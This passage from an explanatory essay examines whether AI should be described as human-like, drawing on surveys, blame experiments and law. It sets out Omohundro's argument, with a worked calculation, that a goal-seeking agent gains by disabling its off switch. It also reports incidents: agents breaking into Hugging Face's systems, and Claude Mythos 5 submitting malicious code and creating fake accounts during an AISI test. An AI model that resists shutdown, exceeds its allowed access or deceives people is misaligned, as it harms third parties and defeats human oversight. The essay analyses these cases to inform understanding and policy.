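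Goedecke argues that people who regard AI as human-like have also made better predictions. He says they "arguably" predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while those on the other side were still making fun of the idea of working agents in April 2025. He concedes that the comparison is partly unfair, because someone can be wrong about how capable agents will become and right about how human they are. Sceptics in 2025 did underestimate agents. But his list of the human-like view's successes includes both agents that cooperated and agents that argued or refused. People do all of these things, so the belief that agents are human-like rules out none of them.

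Sceptics can fit their view to events just as easily as their opponents. *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Salvaggio, 2026) updates "stochastic parrots" to "stochastic flocks", and a sceptic may now add that parrots trained on human writing would imitate human teamwork. Goedecke replies that anyone who says this already agrees with him. Such a sceptic would at least make the same predictions as he does, and an overseer can no longer use the word "parrot" to work out what to expect.

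Predictions made in advance would have been more informative. Suppose one overseer had written in April 2026 that agents under test had a 20 percent chance of organising themselves against instructions, and another had written 2 percent. The event would favour the first overseer's view by 10 to 1. If neither had made a prediction and both could easily explain the event afterwards, it would favour neither view. Most of the published dispute resembles this second case, because Patel, Seth and nearly everyone else quoted in it commented after they knew what had happened.

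OpenAI reduced the agents' guardrails because it relied on the test environment to contain them, which suggests that it expected capable attackers but did not expect them to get out. According to Olson, it had also spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Better words might have helped the staff take those signs seriously, but they could have recognized the signs whatever words they used.

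People also didn't have to accept Patel's picture to justify closer monitoring. Suppose a review of the agents' messages costs $10,000 and would prevent a loss of $50 million. By the rule for checking in the previous section, the review is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 5,000. Someone who sees the agents as badly secured software would put the chance well above that, as would someone who sees them as a crowd of people, and only someone who thought they were inert would put it below.

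The two accounts differ more over what agents will do for one another. Rao's essay calls for experiments in which they predict different results. For example, researchers could let agents exchange messages in an isolated environment and, in half the runs, replace words such as "collective" and "sacrifice" with neutral codes that carry the same instructions. Supporters of each account would have to write down their predictions before the first run. If the agents helped one another just as often with the codes, the words' social meaning would have made little difference. If they helped less, an overseer would have reason to expect agents to respond to appeals to loyalty, whether or not they feel any.

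## Which fears depend on a human picture of AI

Most people learned some of their fears of AI from fiction. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel against their makers and destroy them. The *Terminator* films tell a similar story. Critics have long argued that such stories make people afraid of the wrong things. This criticism fits some fears much better than others, because only some assume that a machine has a human-like mind.

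### Robot stories and quieter harms

The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, produced with a Cambridge research centre, drew on four workshops with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others. It argues that most people know little about how AI works, so they rely on their own experience and on stories. Fictional AI is often a humanoid at war with people, because storytellers need conflict and film-makers need characters that actors can play. These images could overshadow problems that are harder to dramatise, such as fragile digital infrastructure, biased decisions and loss of privacy. False fears could also lead people to turn down useful technology, or governments to regulate things that do not need it.

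The report also cites some participants in a workshop on earlier technologies who thought fear of nuclear power had done some good, because it led people in the field to make safety part of their working culture.

The following year, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported a survey of 1,078 people in the UK in *Scary Robots*. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42 percent mentioned computers doing things such as learning or deciding, and 25 percent mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues suggested that people who picture robots may worry about armed killers instead of biased algorithms. Their survey could not test this, because none of the eight hopes and fears it covered involved bias. About half of the respondents were concerned that AI would replace people in jobs and relationships, more than the 45 percent who were concerned about rebellion, in which computers would become more powerful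 than people.

Hoes and Gilardi later tested the idea of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, a few headlines are a much weaker influence than a lifetime of robot films. The Royal Society's concern about regulation may also still be justified, because it is harder for a parliament to legislate on two problems at once than for a person to worry about both.

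### What people fear now

More recent surveys suggest that people mostly fear things other than robot uprisings. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll of 2,545 Americans by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in October 2026. Of those polled, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. A third saw a high risk of human extinction.

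Other polls find much more fear of extinction, mainly because they ask a different question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could reasonably be concerned without calling the risk high. When Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about autonomous agents harming humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the same ranking from a separate survey that month.

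Concern about jobs is growing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 percent of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. People in other countries also worry about losing control of AI. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, many of whom imagined AI "taking control".

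AI researchers share many of the public's everyday worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 researchers' answers from the summer of 2024. Researchers and the British public chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When the researchers named their single greatest worry, 11 percent described malicious use and only 3 percent existential risk, with a further 4 percent naming alignment and control. Each could name only one worry, so others may also have worried about existential risk. The survey predates the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

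Films cannot explain all of the recent change in opinion, because American liberals and conservatives have presumably seen much the same films, but only liberals have become more worried. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

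### Five assumptions behind the fears

Two people who tell a pollster that AI might harm humanity may fear different things, such as a vengeful robot or a program that nobody knows how to stop. So it is more useful to sort fears by what would have to be true of the AI, or of the people around it, for the harm to happen.

| What the fear assumes | Example | Does it need a human-like mind? |
|---|---|---|
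| AI has human motives | A household robot comes to resent taking orders and attacks its owner. | Yes |
| AI is conscious | A company mistreats thousands of chatbots that can suffer. | Yes |
| AI pursues a badly specified goal | An agent with orders to shorten a hospital's waiting list deletes patients from it. | No |
| AI fails unnoticed | Accounting software reports false shortfalls, and courts believe it. | No |
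| People misuse AI | A criminal uses AI to break into a bank's computers. | No |

Consciousness alone would not make AI dangerous to people, since a creature can feel pain without wanting revenge. It would make AI a possible victim, but it would make AI a threat only if the AI also had some motive.

Most of the fears in the polls do not depend on AI having a human-like mind. Job loss could happen without any failure or bad intention, if AI worked well and employers bought it. Loss of control is harder to classify, because people who fear it may be imagining either a machine with human-like ambition or one that pursues a badly specified goal.

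Sceptics who object to human-like language can miss that difference. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argued in November 2026 that journalists can exaggerate the threat from AI by attributing human intentions and emotions to it. That is a fair objection to a story about a resentful robot. But a reader who stops believing in the resentment still has to consider whether the robot's goal could lead it to do harm. (In Hou and colleagues' experiment, a packet about AI's dangers changed some opinions that human-like wording had left alone, so readers may be responding mainly to the dangers described.)

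### Why a goal can be enough

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people could lose control of an AI even if it had no human motives. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Nobody has given it a wish to live, but it can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

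Suppose an agent would complete its task with probability *q* if left alone, but has probability *s* of being stopped first. Its chance of success is (1 − *s*)*q*. Disabling the off switch raises that chance to *q*, a gain of *sq*. With *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.1, the chance rises from 72 to 80 percent. The calculation does not depend on the task or on the agent feeling fear or pride.

Designers can try to remove this reason by penalising tampering. If the agent values success at *R*, it gains from tampering when *sqR* exceeds the expected penalty. For *R* = 100, the gain is 8 points, so a penalty of more than 8 is enough if tampering is always detected. If it is detected only one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 80.

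In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, warned in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that people misjudge those risks when they picture AI as human. He gave the example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that a creature with an entirely different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Yudkowsky thought picturing AI as human was a similar mistake, because human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds. A powerful AI might neither love nor hate people, but still destroy them because it had another use for their atoms.

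Picturing AI as human can make people too calm as well as too frightened. Someone who expects an AI to show anger before it does harm, or to repay kindness, will be reassured by a polite system whatever its goal is.

### Whether human drives come back in

Critics reply that the argument still depends on machines having human instincts. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun argued that people want to survive and dominate because of their evolutionary history. They argued that AI has no such history, so intelligence alone would not make it want either. They considered weapons and economic disruption more realistic dangers.

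This argument is a good answer to *The Terminator* but a weak one to Omohundro, whose robot has no survival instinct and protects itself only because it can't win games while switched off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it's switched off.

A stronger objection is that the argument assumes an unusually single-minded agent, closer to the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks than to most software. Such an agent considers every available action, including disabling its off switch, and judges each one only by how well it serves one goal. A translation program does not consider its off switch, and an agent that does might treat an instruction to stop as part of its task. The claim about "almost any goal" is also weak evidence about the goals AI systems will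 have, since developers do not choose them at random and deliberately reward models for following instructions.

Omohundro's argument is therefore most convincing for systems that plan over many steps and whose training mainly rewarded success. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems fit this description fairly well, but one incident doesn't show that such behaviour is inevitable. Some of these agents also gave up their own chances in order to help others, which a purely single-minded agent would do only if it served its goal.

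Language models also complicate the point about evolution. They did not evolve, but they learned from text written by people who did, including many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model might resist being stopped because resisting served its goal, or because it was imitating those stories. Developers would need to know which, since specifying the goal better might not stop the imitation.

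### When "only a machine" hides a danger

People who see AI as mere machinery can make the opposite mistake and regard loss of control as impossible, because they think a machine cannot want anything and so cannot resist anyone. But the calculation about the off switch requires only that a system select actions by their expected results, which a machine can do whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

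Some of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey described AI in similar terms. One worried most that people fail to recognise that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another rejected the idea of a superintelligent AI going rogue like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and worried about how people would use much "stupider" systems. That researcher may be right that misuse is the greater danger, but a system can pursue a badly specified goal without resembling HAL, so rejecting the film's picture does not settle whether people could lose control.

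A third researcher thought people should understand AI roughly as well as they understand a washing machine. The comparison suggests that anyone can unplug a machine that goes wrong, but they would have to notice the problem, know which computers are involved and be able to manage without them. OpenAI's staff took days to notice the break-in, and an organisation that depends on a computer as heavily as Weizenbaum feared could not simply unplug it.

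The difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible" matters when someone has to pay for precautions, because a person who thinks a loss is impossible would spend nothing to prevent it, however large it might be.

### Reading about AI and reading about other science

Even ordinary news about AI can meet with distrust. To study this, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly assigned 1,491 American adults in March and April 2024 to read three short texts about either AI (744 people) or other scientific advances (747 people). After each text, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the advance, how well they understood it, whether it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and how excited it made them.

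People trusted the AI advances less on all three topics. The table gives the gap in standard deviations and the part of it that the researchers' analysis attributes to fear:

| Topic | AI text | Other text | Trust gap | Part due to fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The models behind ChatGPT | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 | 16% |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 | 7% |
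| Relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 | 10% |

Fear was the largest of the four factors for language, but not for medicine or relationships. For medicine, people were not much more afraid of the cancer software than of the experimental treatment, but they were less excited by it, and this lower excitement accounted for almost half of the gap. For relationships, the largest factor was that people saw less benefit to society. Together, the four factors accounted for 46 percent of the gap for language, 90 percent for medicine and 64 percent for relationships.

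The researchers' summary, Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, says that people "still tend to mistrust AI when they read about it". But the experiment shows only that people trusted these AI advances less than the other advances. It does not show that reading about AI lowers trust, because there was no group that read nothing.

The AI and non-AI texts also differed in other ways. A companionship chatbot is a product with obvious drawbacks, whereas readers don't have to do anything in response to a finding about brain chemistry. The two medical texts, which both described a new way to fight cancer, were the most alike and produced the smallest gap. The role of emotion is also uncertain because participants rated their feelings and their trust at the same time. Distrust may have dampened their excitement, lack of excitement may have lowered their trust, or both.

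Brookings warns that low trust could create pressure for hasty regulation or even bans. The experiment did not measure support for either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and CBS News found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether. People who distrust AI may therefore want it checked rather than banned.

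### How misplaced fear changes delegation

A misplaced fear can keep people from using a system that would help them. In the contract example from the first section, delegating to an AI that is right 97 percent of the time is worth $18 more per summary than having a person do the work. A manager who wrongly suspects that the program has its own agenda, and subtracts $20 for that risk, will keep the work with her staff.

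Fear of one system can also leave a riskier one unexamined. Suppose a city can afford to inspect only one of two systems, a care robot that causes $20,000 of harm a year or a program for assigning police patrols that causes $500,000. If an inspection halves the harm, inspecting the robot prevents $10,000 of harm a year and inspecting the program prevents $250,000. A city that chooses the robot because it looks more frightening therefore allows $240,000 more harm a year than if it had inspected the program.

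*Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports on a Royal Society survey in which British people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI for predictive policing or diagnosing disease. Fear of self-driving cars is reasonable because they can kill. But a household can return a device it dislikes, while people whose streets a policing program singles out may never learn that it exists. The survey doesn't show whether people examined policing software less carefully because they feared it less.

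More recent American preferences more closely match how serious a mistake would be. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that in March 2026 people were fairly comfortable letting AI proofread or search online, and less comfortable letting it diagnose illness, do their taxes, handle their finances or drive their taxis. Trusting AI less with the second group is a sensible first rule, because mistakes there usually do more harm. The rule works less well when a task that seems harmless has serious consequences. A man who would never let AI diagnose him may still use it to search online about his chest pain, and he may not think of the answer as a diagnosis.

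## Who is blamed when AI is described as acting

When Stanford's medical centre drew up its first COVID-19 vaccine list in 2020, it included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, although they were treating patients and some people on the list worked from home. The leadership apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". But someone at the hospital had chosen to use the algorithm, and someone had decided what it should count. Joo (2024) observes in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that blaming the software can help such people avoid blame themselves.

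When people hear about a harm, they look for whoever did it, and the subject of an active verb is the obvious candidate. "The model went rogue" supplies one. A listener who wants to know who set the task or switched off the safeguards has to look beyond the sentence. "Engineers ran a hacking test in a badly sealed environment" can describe the same event, and it supplies different culprits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel made this complaint about the word "rogue" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

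Such wording excuses people only if it reduces the blame they receive. The experimental evidence that it does this is much weaker than the evidence that it draws blame to the system.

### An artist or a tool

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. A Paris collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the image, which was apparently made with lightly adapted code that a 19-year-old, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Christie's nevertheless told the public that an artificial intelligence had created the portrait, and Obvious kept all the money.

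In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) turned the case into an experiment with about 320 people. Some read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted for itself. The work either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants then rated how responsible each party was and divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans.

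When the story presented the AI as an artist, the responsibility attributed to it was about 0.3 standard deviations higher, going by the reported test statistics. The human artist's was almost 0.4 lower, but that of the technologist who had written the learning algorithm was about 0.35 higher. Allocations of money shifted in the same directions, and the pattern held for both the sale and the fine.

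In this experiment, describing the AI as an agent led people to blame the user less and the maker more, although critics of such language usually worry that it protects makers. A company that both builds and runs a model is in both positions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would be blamed more or less overall. Under either description, the human artist was still seen as the most responsible person.

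Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two stories differed in more than vocabulary. In one, the AI artist acted independently, while in the other, a person operated the AI as a tool. Participants may have been responding to this difference in what the AI did.

### Giving the AI a name and a hobby

In one experiment, Joo tested a more extreme description. The 163 participants read about an AI that had done something wrong, such as putting high-status staff first in line for vaccines. Some read a version that described the AI as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog, who liked coffee and *Star Wars*. The rest read a version that described it as a program. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human-like description raised ratings of the AI's fault from 2.36 to 3.03. Ratings of the company's fault went from 5.63 to 6.04, and ratings of the programmers' fault went from 5.78 to 6.13. Those last two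 changes could be due to chance, but they give no sign that people blamed the company less.

The result differed in an experiment where 101 people had to divide 100 percent of the responsibility for showing violent videos to a three-year-old. Describing the AI as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions, raised its share from 5.8 to 10.2 percent, while the company's share fell from 29.5 to 23.2 percent.

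Joo treats this as an early sign of scapegoating. However, a larger share for the AI means a smaller share for someone else, even if participants think the company behaved just as badly. Both differences also reached the usual threshold for significance only because the test was one-sided, which means it counted only changes in the predicted direction. Even when it was called Tony, the AI received a smaller share than any other party, including the government.

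Research on robots also supports the first half of the mechanism. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites one study in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task, and another in which a robot that behaved autonomously got more blame or credit than one that didn't. Hou and colleagues changed a few verbs, a far milder manipulation than inventing a man with a dog, and detected no effect on how people assigned responsibility.

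### Who chose the crime

People respond much more strongly to what they believe the AI decided. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts and asked them to rate how much blame each party deserved, from 0 to 100.

| Story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
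|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek money and influence, and chooses hacking. | 49 | 73 |

Blame depended on who had picked the illegal means. If the AI had picked them, it made no difference whether it had also picked the goal. Saying that an AI "went rogue" can therefore affect who is blamed, because it implies that the AI picked the means, as in the lower two rows. In the Hugging Face case the phrase was half true, since people had ordered attacks but apparently not that one.

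In the table, a user who orders a theft gets 87 points of blame, while one who asks for money and lets the AI find a way to get it gets 50. This difference gives people who want an AI to do something wrong a reason to keep their instructions vague.

Participants blamed an AI less than a human for obeying the same order. In Carro and Lagnado's original story, a human ordered an AI to hack the accounts, and the AI's blame score was 47. When the roles were swapped, the human who obeyed scored 87, about the same as the human who had given the order in the original story. Participants seem to have assumed that a person, unlike a machine, can refuse an order.

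Participants did consider an AI's makers when a story mentioned them. In another study, the story included a developer who had either skipped safety tests or seen the danger in tests and released the system anyway. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the theft. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI barely changed.

A more mechanical description also reduced blame on the user who had asked only for money. That blame fell from 50 to 28 when the story split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Perhaps people spread blame over however many parties a story includes. These comparisons are less reliable than those in the table because the researchers recruited the later groups separately, and the average age in those groups was 45 or 46 instead of 38.

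### Handing over a moral choice

If using an AI reduces the blame people receive for mistakes, they may hand decisions to it for that reason. Suppose a manager makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time and the blame for each mistake costs her $1,000, an average of $50 per decision. An AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, but she receives only 30 percent of the blame for its mistakes, so its decisions cost her an average of $30 each. She is better off delegating, but the people affected by the decisions suffer twice as many mistakes.

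Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, looked for this motive in a decision with real consequences. By default, the researchers would give $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child. Participants could switch to a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children, or hand over the choice and never learn the outcome. Half could hand it to an AI and half to another participant. The researchers carried out one decision in ten.

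Earlier studies found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Yet in an experiment with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 percent of those offered an AI delegated to it, compared with 6.75 percent of those offered a human. In a second experiment, with 4,843 Germans and Americans, 27.8 percent delegated to the AI and 18.3 percent to the human.

The best evidence that people were escaping responsibility comes from the second experiment, where the decision was only hypothetical for some participants:

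| Share who would delegate | Hypothetical decision | Real decision |
|---|---|---|
| To an AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| To a human | 20.7% | 15.9% |

When the decision had real consequences, people found delegating to the AI more attractive and delegating to a human less so. People who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. Those offered the AI rated its ability to make such choices at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was not. Among those offered a human, the ratings did not differ. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people persuaded themselves to think more highly of the AI so that handing over the decision would look sensible rather than evasive.

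The reasons people gave in the first experiment suggest that more of them delegated to the AI than to a human mainly because they thought it would decide better, not because they wanted to hand over responsibility. Thirty people said they chose the AI because they expected a better decision, and one person gave that reason for choosing a human. This difference could account for 29 of the 41 extra people who delegated to the AI. The number who wanted to hand over responsibility was almost the same in both groups, at 12 of those who delegated to a human (44 percent) and 13 of those who delegated to the AI (19 percent). The percentages differ because far more people chose the AI.

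Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief was itself an excuse. That may have been true for some people, but a dozen in the human group admitted to avoiding responsibility, so admitting it cannot have been very embarrassing. People also preferred the AI in the hypothetical version, where they had no responsibility to escape. The gap is probably due partly to escaping responsibility, with much of the rest due to ordinary trust in the AI's judgement.

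That faith was misplaced in one respect, because the researchers had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. Anyone who handed it the decision hoping for a wiser answer got an imitation of those participants' choices.

### Three companies and their models

Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own words. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

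The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the phrase about a separate entity to the airline, but it was the tribunal's paraphrase. In February 2024 the tribunal decided that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

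When Reuters asked xAI about the sexualised images in the Grok case, Ball reports, its press office replied only "legacy media lies". A user had asked Grok for an apology, and the resulting text expressed deep regret and mentioned a review by xAI. Newsweek's headline described Grok as apologising. Without any argument from xAI, readers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that somebody had accepted responsibility and begun repairs. The writer Parker Molloy called such reporting "a gift to tech companies".

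The same confusion can work against a company. Two publishers suing Google over copyright cited an answer in which its chatbot Gemini "confirmed" that a novel was in its training data. An employee's admission would matter because the employee might have been there when developers chose the data. Ball objects that Gemini cannot determine which books its developers used.

Anthropic, by contrast, described its own product in terms of character. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious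 code to a real software project, which it had mistaken for part of the exercise. When the maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to vouch for it, but the maintainer refused again. Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

"Dishonesty" suggests knowing that a real person is being deceived. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested something close to this by replaying the run with altered notes. Warning the model before the attack that real people could be hurt cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83 to 13 percent. Once an attack was under way, the model gave it up in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real.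 The model looks mistaken in the first result and indifferent in the second. Knowing how the timing of a warning affects the model is more useful for preventing a repeat than finding the right word for its character.

Neither organisation used the model's conduct to excuse itself. AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected (AISI, 2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour. Who has to fix the problem depends on the explanation, since Anthropic has to retrain a dishonest model while AISI has to rebuild an insecure test.

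A short news report can leave out the part people played in what an agent did. The Record wrote that the agent had done it all "without human instruction". People had told the agent to break into a network and had left it connected to the internet, though nobody had told it to invent people.

### Dogs, employees and hammers

People can describe a system as acting without excusing its owner. Someone who says "the dog bit the postman" can still blame the dog's owner, and many legal systems make owners pay for some of the harm their animals do even if the owners were careful. Employers are likewise liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, although employees have minds and make their own choices. Someone can therefore believe that a model lied and still hold the company responsible. Air Canada would have faced the same claim if a human clerk, rather than its chatbot,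 had given Moffatt the wrong answer.

The comparison with employees is imperfect because a company can sack an employee and a court can fine one, but an AI owns nothing and cannot pay. Blaming an AI is harmless in conversation, but in a settlement it can reduce what the victim recovers. If a court assigned the AI 10 percent of a $100,000 loss, roughly the share that Joo's participants gave to Tony, the victim would be $10,000 short unless the law made somebody else cover it.

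Calling AI a tool can also be unfair, by shifting blame from its maker to its user. People blame the carpenter for a crooked nail, not the company that made the hammer. Similarly, in Epstein and colleagues' experiment, describing AI as a tool put more responsibility on the artist and less on the technologist. That is reasonable when the user can see what the tool is doing, but less so when the maker knows of a fault the user cannot find.

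Users are also easy to blame because they are close by. Epstein and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which outrage falls on the person nearest to a failure, such as the airline clerk a passenger shouts at over a cancelled flight. The subpostmasters in the Horizon scandal were in that position, although nobody thought of Horizon as an agent.

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 people in four countries, found that British participants blamed people more for producing harmful content with a language model than for producing it without one.

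### What the law takes AI to be

A legislature can decide who is legally responsible for what AI does without deciding whether AI has a mind. The law already treats companies and a river in New Zealand as legal persons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options, so the money would still have come from people.

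In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the idea of giving robots legal status as "electronic persons". They thought its supporters overestimated real robots and were too influenced by science fiction. Other critics feared that manufacturers would use electronic persons to avoid liability, as companies sometimes do with subsidiaries that have no assets. If a robot with $1 million of insurance caused $5 million of harm, and the law held only the robot responsible, its victims would have to bear $4 million of it themselves.

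The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need it. European law has moved toward treating AI as a product. A revised directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

Some American states, including Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), have pre-emptively denied legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural world. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient, fixing that view in law whatever researchers later found. Denying AI personhood also doesn't settle which human being has to pay when AI causes harm.

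California law addresses the excuse more directly. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that other people share the fault. The law does not settle whether AI really acts for itself, but advertising a model as autonomous would not help a company in court.

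China's regulators have focused on human-like design. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, companies could keep selling artificial companions but would be responsible for their safety. They would have to tell users they were dealing with AI and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user spoke of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation.

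The reminders would help users who had lost track of what they were talking to. They would do less for someone like Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew that ELIZA was a program. The requirement for a human to take over does not depend on what the user believes, so it is likely to be more dependable.

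## Other ways to describe AI

A law can make a company pay for what its AI does without settling what AI is, but people deciding what to hand over to AI need some idea of what it is, because they have to guess how well it will do. Researchers have suggested several descriptions of AI as neither human-like nor mere machinery. Some change only the words. Others compare AI to an actor, a market or electricity, and each comparison draws attention to different failures.

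### Names that assume the answer

In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which attacked the habits of his own field. According to Dr. Dobb's, it concentrated on three mistakes, including the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer hopes some code will do. In a passage that Bender and Inie quote in Tech Policy Press, McDermott imagined a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. By choosing that name, the researcher assumes what he needs to show, and he may mislead many people, most of all himself. McDermott said the researcher should call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it "implements some part of understanding".

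The same exercise works on a product. If a company offers a city a "Case Understanding Agent", an official who crosses out the name has to ask what goes in, what comes out and how often the output is right. If the answers are good enough, the name can return under McDermott's rule, since he objected only to names that a program's results didn't justify. But the rule doesn't help someone who has to decide before there are any results. A name like "G0034" gives no hint of what to expect, but a clerk who works with the program will still form an idea of it, probably from how it writes.

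### A new vocabulary

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) advise writers to replace human-like words even when a system performs well. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, making people the ones who act, and avoiding metaphors of thinking. They would change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", and "the model shows bias" to "the model reflects bias". They would call a "hallucination" an "undesirable output" and a "goal" a "success condition". For "AI agent" they suggest "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because the acronym is unpleasant, and they invite better ideas.

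Their most useful change for delegation is replacing "good at" with "good for". Someone who hears that a chatbot is good at writing may think of a skilled writer and expect sound health advice too. "Good for" prompts people to ask who is using the chatbot and for what. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing “AI”*, lists this kind of spillover as one of four risks that Bender, Inie and a colleague describe in a longer paper. Glessmer, who writes about university teaching, has also decided to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

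Bender and Inie expect clearer language to reduce misplaced trust. They cite research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". But the wording experiments described earlier found little or no effect on trust, and some readers trusted a product more because they couldn't tell from its plain description that it was AI. Perhaps the name for the whole technology affects trust more than the verbs used to describe what it does.

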